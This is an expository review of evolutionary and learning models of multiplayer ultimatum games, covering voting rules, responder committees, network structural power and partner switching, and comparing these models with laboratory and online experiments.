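People don't always know what others earn. *Learning to be Fair in Multiplayer Ultimatum Games* (Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2016) replaced imitation with the Roth–Erev rule, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each agent keeps a score, called a propensity, for every possible pair of offer and minimum. After each game, the agent adds what it earned to the score of the pair it used and leaves the other scores unchanged. The probability that it picks a given pair for the next game is proportional to that pair's score.

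If an agent has two strategies, each with a score of 1, and earns 0.4 from the first, the scores become 1.4 and 1, and it will use the first strategy 58 percent of the time. If the scores had been 25 each, the same 0.4 would have raised the probability only to 50.4 percent. Agents therefore learn quickly at first and more slowly as scores accumulate. A strategy that earns nothing keeps its score and becomes less likely to be used only because the scores of others rise. Erev and Roth (2007) treat simple learning models like this as descriptions of how people behave in the laboratory.

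In a population of 50 agents, stricter rules again led to higher offers. Larger groups lowered offers when one acceptance was enough and raised them when everyone had to accept. Larger groups also raised the average minimum acceptable offer, which moved towards 0.5 under every rule.

That last result probably reflects a lack of learning rather than a growing demand for fairness. The pie is the same size however many responders share it, so in a large group each responder earns very little from an accepted offer and has little incentive to learn to set a low minimum. An agent that has learned nothing and picks its minimum at random from 0 to 1 has an average minimum of 0.5.

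Proposers who adapt to responders like these would produce the pattern in the offers. If nine responders have random minimums and all must accept, an offer *p* passes with probability *p*⁹. The proposer's average earnings, (1 − *p*)*p*⁹, are highest at *p* = 0.9, which is an equal split per head among ten people. With four responders, the best offer is 0.8, again an equal split. A selfish proposer can thus end up offering an equal split by adapting to responders who behave at random. If one acceptance is enough, the best offers are 0.33 with four responders and 0.23 with nine.

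In a fuller set of simulations, the researchers also let agents update together or one at a time, gave them biased starting strategies, divided the payoffs in other ways, and varied how often agents made errors or forgot past earnings. Strict rules led to higher offers in all of these variants, so the result doesn't depend on one programming choice. But in most of them, responders whose earnings hardly depend on their own votes would learn slowly.

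### Two offers and three strategies

The 2019 model by Santos and colleagues, published with the online experiment on groups of five and ten, has 100 players in groups of ten. Each offer, and each minimum acceptable offer, is either high (0.6 of the pie) or low (0.1).

| Strategy | Offer | Minimum acceptable offer |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-social | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Asocial | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Generous | 0.6 | 0.1 |

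Only pro-social players reject offers, and they reject only low ones. The term "pro-social" slightly overstates their concern for fairness. An offer of 0.6 to nine responders gives each of them 0.067 and leaves the proposer with 0.4, six times as much, whereas an equal split would require an offer of 0.9.

At each step, the program picks one player. With probability 0.02, this player explores by switching to one of the other two strategies at random. Otherwise, the player compares average earnings with a second player and copies that player according to the imitation formula, with β at 1. The numbers of pro-social and asocial players fully describe the population, which gives 5,151 possible states. Because the chances of moving from one state to the next are known, Santos and colleagues can calculate exactly what share of time the population spends in each state in the long run.

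Almost everyone is asocial when few responders need to accept. The shares of pro-social and generous players rise markedly only when eight or all nine responders must accept. Each rule has a tipping point between mostly asocial and mostly high-offering populations. A stricter rule moves this point closer to the asocial end, so more starting mixtures lead to high offers.

The paper's printed formulas don't match its reported results. They average a player's earnings over both roles, and a member of a group of ten is the proposer only one time in ten. When all offers pass, asocial players therefore earn just 0.05 more than the others, and other players copy them only slightly more often than chance. With imitation this weak, exploration would leave little more than half of the population asocial under lenient rules, but the paper reports that almost everyone is. If each member proposes once,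 as in the 2017 simulations, the advantage is 0.5 and about 92 percent become asocial, which fits the reported result. The calculations below use earnings on this larger scale.

### Why the change comes at eight and nine

Suppose 20 percent of the players are pro-social and so reject low offers. A proposer who makes the high offer always keeps 0.40. A proposer who makes the low offer keeps 0.90 if at least *M* of nine responders accept it, and the voting formula gives the chance that this happens.

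| Required acceptances (*M*) | Chance that a low offer passes | Average earnings from a low offer | Share of rejecters at which the low offer stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 100% | 0.90 | 94% |
| 5 | 98% | 0.88 | 52% |
| 7 | 74% | 0.66 | 31% |
| 8 | 44% | 0.39 | 20% |
| 9 | 13% | 0.12 | 9% |

When rejecters make up 20 percent and five of the nine responders must accept, asocial proposers earn more than twice as much as the others. If all nine must accept, asocial proposers earn far less than the others. The last column counts only earnings as a proposer, but including earnings as a responder would hardly change it. With a single responder, the low offer would stop being more profitable once rejecters reached 56 percent. Majority rule is therefore close to the two-person game, as it was in the worked example and in Mexico City.

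To reach these shares, an otherwise asocial population depends on exploration, which keeps about 4 percent of it pro-social. With so few rejecters, a low offer fails 0.5 percent of the time if seven must accept, 5 percent if eight must and 31 percent if all nine must. Explorers lower asocial proposers' payoffs enough to matter only under the strictest rules. The sharp rise at *M* = 8 and *M* = 9 thus depends on the exploration rate as well as on the rule. If players explored more, the rise should begin at a lower *M*.

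### Generous players and the decline of rejection

Once a population reaches high offers, it also has to stay there. Generous players make the same offers as pro-social players but accept everything. They never earn less than pro-social players, and they earn more whenever a pro-social player's vote would be the deciding one against a low offer. In the two-person game, the payoff table in *Deterministic theory of evolutionary games on temporal networks* shows a gap equal to the low offer, because a generous player who meets an asocial one receives that offer, while a pro-social player gets nothing.

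The gap is much smaller in a group. A responder's share of a low offer is a ninth of 0.1, or 0.011, and a rejecter loses it only if their vote is decisive. If 20 percent of responders are rejecters, a rejecter's vote is decisive 17 percent of the time when all nine must accept and 5 percent of the time when five must. Rejecters lose so little that imitation removes them very slowly while asocial players are present.

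Once asocial players are rare, almost nobody makes low offers, and pro-social and generous players earn the same. Imitation then favours neither type, and their shares drift at random. On average, about half of the players are generous, but in a population of 100 with this rate of exploration, their share varies widely. By a rough calculation, drift alone would leave too few players who reject low offers to make such offers unprofitable about 53 percent of the time if five must accept, 22 percent if seven must, 10 percent if eight must and 2 percent if all nine must. During those periods, an explorer who tries the low offer does well, others copy it, and low offers spread again.

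Generous players therefore erode the protection that pro-social players provide, even though they never make low offers. A stricter rule slows the damage because a few remaining rejecters can still block low offers. Santos and colleagues describe a two-person model by Nowak, Page and Sigmund in which reputation sustains rejecters instead. Proposers can find out how a responder behaved before, so a responder who rejects low offers gets better ones later. The group model has no reputations, so only the voting rule sustains rejecters.

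### Adding agents that never change

The same paper also adds a few artificial agents that always play the pro-social strategy and never copy anyone or explore. When five acceptances are required, nearly everyone normally ends up asocial, but having ten such agents among the 100 players raised the long-run share of pro-social players, including the agents, to more than 80 percent. Some starting mixtures still led to the asocial outcome with two or six agents, but none did with ten.

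Santos and colleagues give two reasons. There are more pro-social players to copy, and asocial players are less likely to get low offers past a group. The first effect must come before the second, because ten fixed agents among 90 asocial players are far below the 52 percent needed. A low offer still passes 99.9 percent of the time, and asocial proposers earn 0.90, compared with 0.40 for the agents. The other players still copy the agents sometimes, because under the formula a player has a 38 percent probability of copying someone who earns 0.5 less. Because the agents never copy them, the number of rejecters slowly grows until low offers begin to fail, and from then on high offers earn more as well.

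The fixed agents also limit the spread of generous players. When a generous player and an ordinary pro-social player earn the same, each is equally likely to copy the other. But a fixed agent never copies anyone, so when a generous player meets one, the number of generous players can fall but not rise.

The result therefore depends on players often copying people who earn less than they do. The paper reports similar results for its main model when β is 0.5 or 2, which still gives a 44 or 27 percent chance of copying someone who earns 0.5 less. With β at 10, as in the 2017 simulations, the chance is under 1 percent, and very few players would copy the ten agents. How readily people copy someone who visibly earns less is an empirical question, and the online experiment included no artificial agents. Santos and colleagues propose testing people alongside robots or virtual agents, and mention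 that responders may judge an unfair offer differently when it comes from a machine.

The "long-term social benefit" that the paper attributes to such agents is greater equality. The agents do not raise average earnings, since a population of asocial players earns the same in total as one in which everyone makes high offers. During the transition from the first to the second, some low offers fail and everyone loses a little.

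### Whether the model matches the experiment

Santos and colleagues write that the model's predictions match their experimental results, but the match is only that offers rise with *M* in both. This is a weak test, because almost any theory in which a strict rule raises offers would pass it. The experiment used only the two extreme rules, requiring either one acceptance or all of them, and little changes in the model between one and seven required acceptances.

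An experiment with committees of nine and five required acceptances would distinguish the theories. If proposers made the most profitable offer given the minimums that the online participants stated, they would offer roughly 16 percent of the pie when one responder must accept, 31 percent when five must and 54 percent when all nine must. About two-fifths of the rise would occur by *M* = 5, where nearly everyone in the evolutionary model still offers 10 percent. In the Mexico City experiment, offers under majority rule fell between those under the two unanimity rules, but three responders allow too few steps to distinguish a gradual rise from a sudden jump.

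The sizes of the increases don't match well either. In the model, a complete switch from asocial to high-offering players would raise the average offer from 10 to 60 percent, but online participants in groups of ten raised theirs by 8.9 points. If their offers followed a bell curve, only about 2 percent of them offered 60 percent or more even when everyone had to accept. The model doesn't fit responders any better. It uses groups of ten, and its average minimum rises with *M*, but the rise in groups of ten was the only one that the experiment could not distinguish from chance.

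Real responders also demand far more than the model's do. Again assuming a bell curve, about five in six online participants in the groups of ten probably set their minimum above 10 percent of the pie. In two-person games, about half of responders reject offers below 30 percent, according to *Social Learning in the Ultimatum Game*. With that many rejecters, an offer of 10 percent to nine people would already be a losing one under majority rule, so a strict rule wouldn't be needed to eliminate it.

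A bigger difficulty is that online participants chose only once, without seeing what anyone else earned, so they had no chance to copy successful players. Whatever made them offer more under the strict rule happened in their own thinking within a few minutes. To explain this by evolution, one has to assume that they arrived with a habit, such as being careful when everyone has a veto, that they or their society had acquired earlier. This is plausible, since people do meet groups that require unanimity outside the laboratory, but neither the model nor the experiment provides evidence for it. The model shows that such a habit could spread among players who care only about earnings, but not that people acquired it this way.

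### What a choice between two offers leaves out

The model allows only two offers, so a proposer who wants to satisfy rejecters has to jump from 10 percent to 60, whereas a real proposer could try 25 or 30. The size of the high offer also matters. If it were 90 percent, the equal split, a proposer would give up far more by making it. Low offers would then remain more profitable until 22 percent of players rejected them when all nine must accept, 36 percent when eight must, and 69 percent when five must. It would therefore be harder to bring about an equal split with a strict rule than to bring about the model's "pro-social" offer.

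Following earlier work, Santos and colleagues also omit a fourth strategy, offering 0.1 and rejecting 0.1, which they call paradoxical. It never earns more than the asocial strategy, but explorers would sometimes adopt it, adding rejecters. Under the strictest rules, where a few percent of rejecters make a difference, these extra rejecters could make the population shift sooner.

*Using Minigames to Explain Imperfect Outcomes in the Ultimatum Game* argues that such a cut-down version is unsatisfactory by itself as a substitute for the full two-person game. The full game contains a family of two-offer games, one for each equilibrium at which responders hold out for a particular amount, and a small model is more useful when the modeller specifies which of these games it represents.

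The 2017 simulations let offers and minimums take any of 101 values. When anyone in the population could meet anyone else, in groups of seven, a stricter rule again raised the average offer but, unlike in the two-offer model, did not raise the average minimum. Minimums may rise in the two-offer model because its three strategies tie them to offers. A player can become more demanding as a responder only by becoming pro-social, which also means making high offers. When players can choose the two numbers separately, they can offer more to satisfy the strict rule and still accept little themselves. The 2015 paper's abstract, which reports higher offers together with "more tolerant players", fits that explanation better than the 2019 model does.

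## Models with several proposers, selected committees and networks

The models described so far have one proposer. If several people make an offer together, each can offer less and leave the others to satisfy the responders. Bloembergen and Santos (2019) modelled this situation in *Moderate Responder Committees Maximize Fairness in (N×M)-Person Ultimatum Games*. They had in mind neighbourhoods that trade surplus electricity, such as two pilot communities in Amsterdam.

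### When offers are averaged

Each proposer in the model has their own pie. The group's offer is the average of its members' offers, and it is accepted if it is at least as high as the average of the responders' minimum acceptable offers. Each proposer then keeps whatever they personally did not offer.

Suppose ten proposers each offer 50 points and the responders' average minimum is 45. If one proposer offers 10 instead, the average offer falls to 46. It still passes, and this proposer keeps 90 points while the other nine keep 50. If a second proposer does the same, the average offer falls to 42 and everyone gets nothing. With 50 proposers, six could offer 10 and the average offer would still pass.

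In the experiments of Elbittar and colleagues and of El Zein and colleagues, all members of a proposing group received the same amount, so proposers could not gain in this way.

Averaging responders' minimum acceptable offers also changes which offers pass. If three responders have minimums of 10, 10 and 70, the average is 30. An offer of 20 would pass a majority vote but fails under averaging, while an offer of 30 passes even though it is far below one responder's minimum.

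Bloembergen and Santos simulated 100 proposers and 100 responders in fixed roles. Players copied successful players in the same role, using the same formula as in the one-proposer models. In the basic version, every responder willing to accept the average offer took part, and the rest earned nothing. Offers averaged about 1 percent of the pie, and the minimums responders would accept averaged about 10 percent.

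In the basic version, proposers have an easy task even without free-riding, because they can trade their whole pies if at least as many responders as proposers are willing. Ten proposers therefore need to satisfy only the ten least demanding of the 100 responders. This can't be the only cause of the result, because the result was the same with randomly drawn committees of a fixed size.

The average minimum stayed above the average offer, so many deals failed. Selection does little to stop minimums from drifting upwards. A responder who turns down 1 percent of the pie loses at most 0.01, and with the selection strength of 10 that Bloembergen and Santos used, a player copies someone who earns 0.01 more only 52.5 percent of the time.

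Offers fell further as the number of proposers grew, but part of this fall is consistent with equal earnings. In *Fairness in Multiplayer Ultimatum Games Through Moderate Responder Selection*, a longer account of the same model, Santos and Bloembergen calculate that proposers and responders earn the same when the offer equals the responders' share of all the players. With ten responders, that offer is 50 percent for ten proposers and 20 percent for 40. Ten responders can take up only a quarter of what 40 proposers have to trade, so each proposer earns less and has less to give away.

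### Choosing who sits on the committee

Bloembergen and Santos then ranked the 100 responders by the minimum offer each would accept and gave ten of them seats on the committee. Only those ten received any money. Ten randomly chosen proposers made the offer.

| Responders on the committee | What happened |
|---|---|
| The ten least demanding | Offers stayed extremely low and nearly always passed |
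| The ten in the middle | Offers rose to nearly half the pie and most passed |
| The ten just above the middle | Offers often swung between fair and unfair periods |
| The ten most demanding | Minimums rose and most offers failed |

Only responders with seats can earn money, so the ranking rule determines which minimums are worth copying. If the least demanding responders get the seats, responders have to ask for less than the others to earn anything, and minimums fall towards zero. If the seats go to the most demanding, minimums rise until proposers can no longer match them and nearly every offer fails. All strategies then earn almost nothing, so they change almost at random.

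When the committee consists of the ten responders with the middle minimums, a responder who asks for much more or much less than the others doesn't get a seat. Undercutting the rest therefore doesn't help, and minimums stay close together. Responders earned about 32 times as much under this rule as they did with the least demanding committee, and proposers earned slightly more than half as much. The increase for responders was so large because they had been getting between 1 and 2 percent of the pie.

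A committee of moderates therefore moves money from proposers to responders. It can't increase the total, because the ten proposers and ten responders divide ten pies whenever an offer passes, and offers to the least demanding committee already passed.

The result for the middle ten is also fragile, since moving the committee up only five places in the ranking produced the swings. Bloembergen and Santos leave the cause for later work, but it may be that a committee slightly more demanding than the median gradually raises minimums until offers start to fail.

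Bloembergen and Santos call their finding a practical message for designing institutions, but it applies to few real committees. Members of a union or a parliament usually accept deals that also cover the people they represent, whereas responders without a seat in the model get nothing and so compete for the seats.

### Demanding neighbours in a network

In these simulations, any member of one side could meet any member of the other. People usually deal with the same few others. The 2017 simulations by Santos and colleagues show that limiting interactions in this way can make a group rule more effective. They placed 1,000 players in networks with an average of six links each. Every player forms a group with their neighbours, so someone with six neighbours belongs to seven groups, their own and one centred on each neighbour. Everyone proposes once per group, as in the version without a network,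 but players copy only their neighbours.

Santos and colleagues call the feature that matters "structural power". The structural power of player A over player B is the share of B's groups that also include A:

(2 × *d* + *c*)/(*k* + 1),

where *d* is 1 if A and B are neighbours and 0 if they are not, *c* is the number of neighbours they have in common, and *k* is B's number of neighbours. Two neighbours always meet in at least two groups, and they meet once more for each neighbour they share. If B has six neighbours and shares none of them with A, A is in two of B's seven groups. If they share four, A is in six of the seven.

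A network's structural power is the average structural power across all pairs of players who meet. It is 0.5 if players in a ring are each linked to the three nearest players on each side. If the same number of links join players at random, it is about 0.17, because hardly any of a player's neighbours are linked to each other.

Offers and minimums were higher in the ring than in the random network. When Santos and colleagues required a larger share of responders to accept, offers rose in every kind of network, but minimums rose only in the ring.

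The ring also differs from a random network in other ways, most obviously because a player's neighbours tend to be neighbours of each other. To separate the effect of this clustering from that of structural power, Santos and colleagues built a ring in which no two neighbours of a player were linked, then rewired it step by step. Clustering stayed near zero throughout, while offers and minimums fell as structural power fell.

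Their explanation is that a demanding responder with high structural power is in most of a stingy neighbour's groups and, when all must accept, can block nearly all of that neighbour's offers. In a random network, the stingy player meets different people in each group, so blocking the offers would take a different demanding responder in each. The argument is weaker for the rewired ring, where only half of the six responders had to accept. One rejection could not block an offer there, so several demanding players had to be in the same groups, which copying between neighbours makes more likely.

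Local copying helps demanding players in another way. Suppose a proposer offers 10 percent to six responders and one of them blocks it. The responder loses 0.017 of the pie and the proposer loses 0.9. If the two are neighbours, the responder now looks much more successful than the proposer, who may copy the responder's strategy. In the model of Bloembergen and Santos, by contrast, a responder is compared only with other responders. Everyone on the committee loses the same amount when an offer is blocked, and the proposers' losses don't make the responder's strategy more attractive.

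Santos and colleagues calculated the structural power of seven real networks, including samples of Facebook friendships, company email and joint authorship of physics papers. It ranged from 0.14 to 0.41, always above that of comparable random networks but below the ring's 0.5. Most of the real networks had less structural power than the networks in which the decision rule also raised minimums.

### Responders who can leave

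Takesue, Ozawa and Morikawa (2016), in *Evolution of favoritism and group fairness in a co-evolving three-person ultimatum game*, model one proposer and two responders, where one acceptance is enough. The proposer may offer the responders different amounts, and so can win one vote while giving the other responder almost nothing. The outvoted responder may still be able to stop dealing with the proposer.

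Each of the 1,000 players has a type, which is a position on a circle, and a strategy of three numbers: an offer to the responder whose type is more similar, an offer to the other responder, and the minimum offer they will accept. At each step, either one player copies a neighbour's strategy and type, or one player switches partners. A player who switches cuts the links to both other participants in the game where they earned least, then links to two random players.

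When players rarely switched partners, proposers favoured the responder who resembled them. In one set of simulations where 5 percent of steps were switches, cases where only the favoured responder accepted were 13.7 times as common as cases where only the other one did. With 40 percent, the ratio was 1.8, and proposers treated the two responders more alike but still kept most of the pie. With still more switching, both offers rose sharply, to around a third of the pie each.

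Leaving therefore discouraged low offers, as a veto does under a stricter rule. A neglected responder could not block the offer, but it gave them their worst result, so they cut the link. Players add up their earnings from all their games, so proposers who lost links also lost income, and fewer players copied them. Offers stopped rising when the two responders together received about two-thirds, because beyond that a player's worst game was usually one in which they had been the proposer.

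Takesue and colleagues found that favouritism disappeared if both responders had to accept, as one would expect when the proposer needs both votes. Even under this rule, generous offers required frequent switching.

Switching had little effect through responders' minimum acceptable offers. At low switching rates, it made demanding responders worse off, because a rejection can leave everyone in the game with nothing and the responder with fewer links. At high rates, minimums hardly mattered as long as they were below what proposers were already offering.

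### Many proposers and many responders

In *Fairness in Multi-Proposer-Multi-Responder Ultimatum Game* (Krakovská, Hanel and Broom, 2024), several proposers compete for several responders, and there is no group decision. Each proposer announces how they would split their own pie. The responders see all the offers, and each independently picks one proposer or none. If several pick the same proposer, the computer pays one of them at random. A proposer whom nobody picks gets nothing.

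Responders should not all choose the best offer, because they would then compete for it. If two proposers offer 40 and 50 points to two responders, each responder picks the lower offer one time in three in equilibrium. Either choice then yields 33.3 points on average, so neither responder gains by changing. If one offer is less than half the other, both responders ignore it.

Proposers who keep a larger share run a greater risk that no responder chooses them. With two proposers and two responders, the only equilibrium with positive offers is an equal split, and every player earns 37.5 points on average. A quarter of the total points is lost on average because both responders sometimes pick the same proposer. Responders still do better when they cannot coordinate, because if they could agree to go to different proposers, each proposer would be sure of a responder and would offer nothing.

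With very many players and equal numbers on both sides, the equilibrium offer is 58.2 percent of the pie. Counting those who miss out, responders earn 36.8 percent of a pie on average and proposers earn 26.4 percent. If people switched roles until both paid the same, there would be 87 proposers for every 100 responders, and everyone would earn 31.8 percent on average.

Krakovská and colleagues suggest that a responder in the ordinary two-person game may think it fair to get what they would earn in such a community, 36.8 or 31.8 percent. They note that dictators give away about 28 to 31 percent in pooled data, and that one study found an average minimum acceptable offer of 30.8 percent. The comparison is loose because a dictator's gift and a responder's minimum measure different things, and the average minimum in Schank and Miller's summary, 27.1 percent, is further from the model's figures.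 Krakovská and colleagues present their model as only part of the explanation of fairness.

### How the assumptions differ

| Model | Who copies whom | Roles | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloembergen and Santos | Players copy members of their own side | Fixed | Proposers keep what they did not offer; only seated responders share the rest |
| Santos and colleagues (2017) | Players copy neighbours | Everyone proposes once per group | Responders share equally |
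| Takesue and colleagues | Players copy neighbours | Drawn at random for each game | Each responder gets the amount offered to them |
| Krakovská and colleagues | No copying in the main analysis | Fixed | One responder per proposer |

The meaning of an unfair outcome depends on whether roles are fixed. Low offers make one side permanently richer if they are, but the gains and losses even out if players take turns as proposer.

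In some models, a player's position determines who proposes. In *Evolution of collective fairness in complex networks through degree-based role assignment* (2021), giving the role to players with few links raises offers. When well-connected players propose, stricter voting rules reduce the unfairness. In the two-person model of *More Than Opinions* (2025), the proposer is chosen by the players' relative status, which they judge by visible features and their own values.

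Recent models do not seem to have changed the group decision rule. *More Than Opinions* has only one responder. *Fairness in the multi-proposer-multi-responder ultimatum game* (Krakovská, Hanel and Broom, 2025), the journal version of the many-proposer paper, adds an evolutionary simulation but keeps the same matching rule.

### Tests with people

The closest experiment, by Han, Ma and colleagues (2025) in *Coordination of network heterogeneity and individual preferences promotes collective fairness*, used ordinary two-person games in a network. In each session, 24 proposers and 24 responders first played 30 rounds with changing partners. The researchers then identified the six responders with the highest minimum acceptable offers, whom they call leaders, and fixed everyone's partners for another 30 rounds. In one treatment, every responder had four proposers as partners. In the other two,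 some responders had seven and the rest had three. The leaders had seven partners in one of these treatments and three in the other.

Offers were highest, at 47.9 out of 100, when the leaders had the well-connected places. Han and colleagues use a model to explain why position should matter. Suppose leaders reject 20 points but accept 40, and the other responders accept either. With four partners each, leaders account for a quarter of all games. A proposer who offers 20 then keeps 80 in three games out of four, for an average of 60, the same as from offering 40. If the leaders have seven partners each, they account for seven games in 16, and the low offer earns an average of only 45. With three partners each, the average is 65.

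The model doesn't fit the whole experiment. It predicts the lowest offers when the leaders have the fewest partners, but the lowest offers came from the network in which everyone had four partners. The evidence is also limited because, as in Mexico City, only the sessions are independent observations. The first three treatments had 144 responders in total, which makes six sessions, or two per treatment if Han and colleagues divided them evenly.

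This experiment supports the idea that a demanding responder has more effect when more proposers face them. It doesn't test structural power, because a rejection in a two-person game blocks only that game and doesn't reduce any other responder's earnings. Testing structural power would require people to play in overlapping groups, keeping the number of links the same while varying the amount of overlap, under at least two voting rules.

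Nobody seems to have tested the other models directly. The free-riding in Bloembergen and Santos's model would be the easiest to test. An experimenter could average the offers of three or ten proposers, let each keep what they did not offer, and compare this with a version in which all proposers keep the same amount. Testing the committee result would take many rounds, because it depends on responders learning which minimums win a seat. Testing partner switching would also require repeated rounds, and Han and colleagues kept partners fixed in the second half of their experiment.

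Krakovská and colleagues compared their figures only with existing data from two-person games. Their idea leads to a sharper prediction than the two percentages they propose, because responders' expected earnings depend heavily on how many players are on each side. A responder earns 13.5 percent of a pie on average when there are two responders for every proposer, and 60.7 percent when there are two proposers for every responder. If people take their sense of a fair share from such markets, participants who had just played in a market with more responders should accept much smaller offers in a one-on-one game than participants who had played in one with more proposers.
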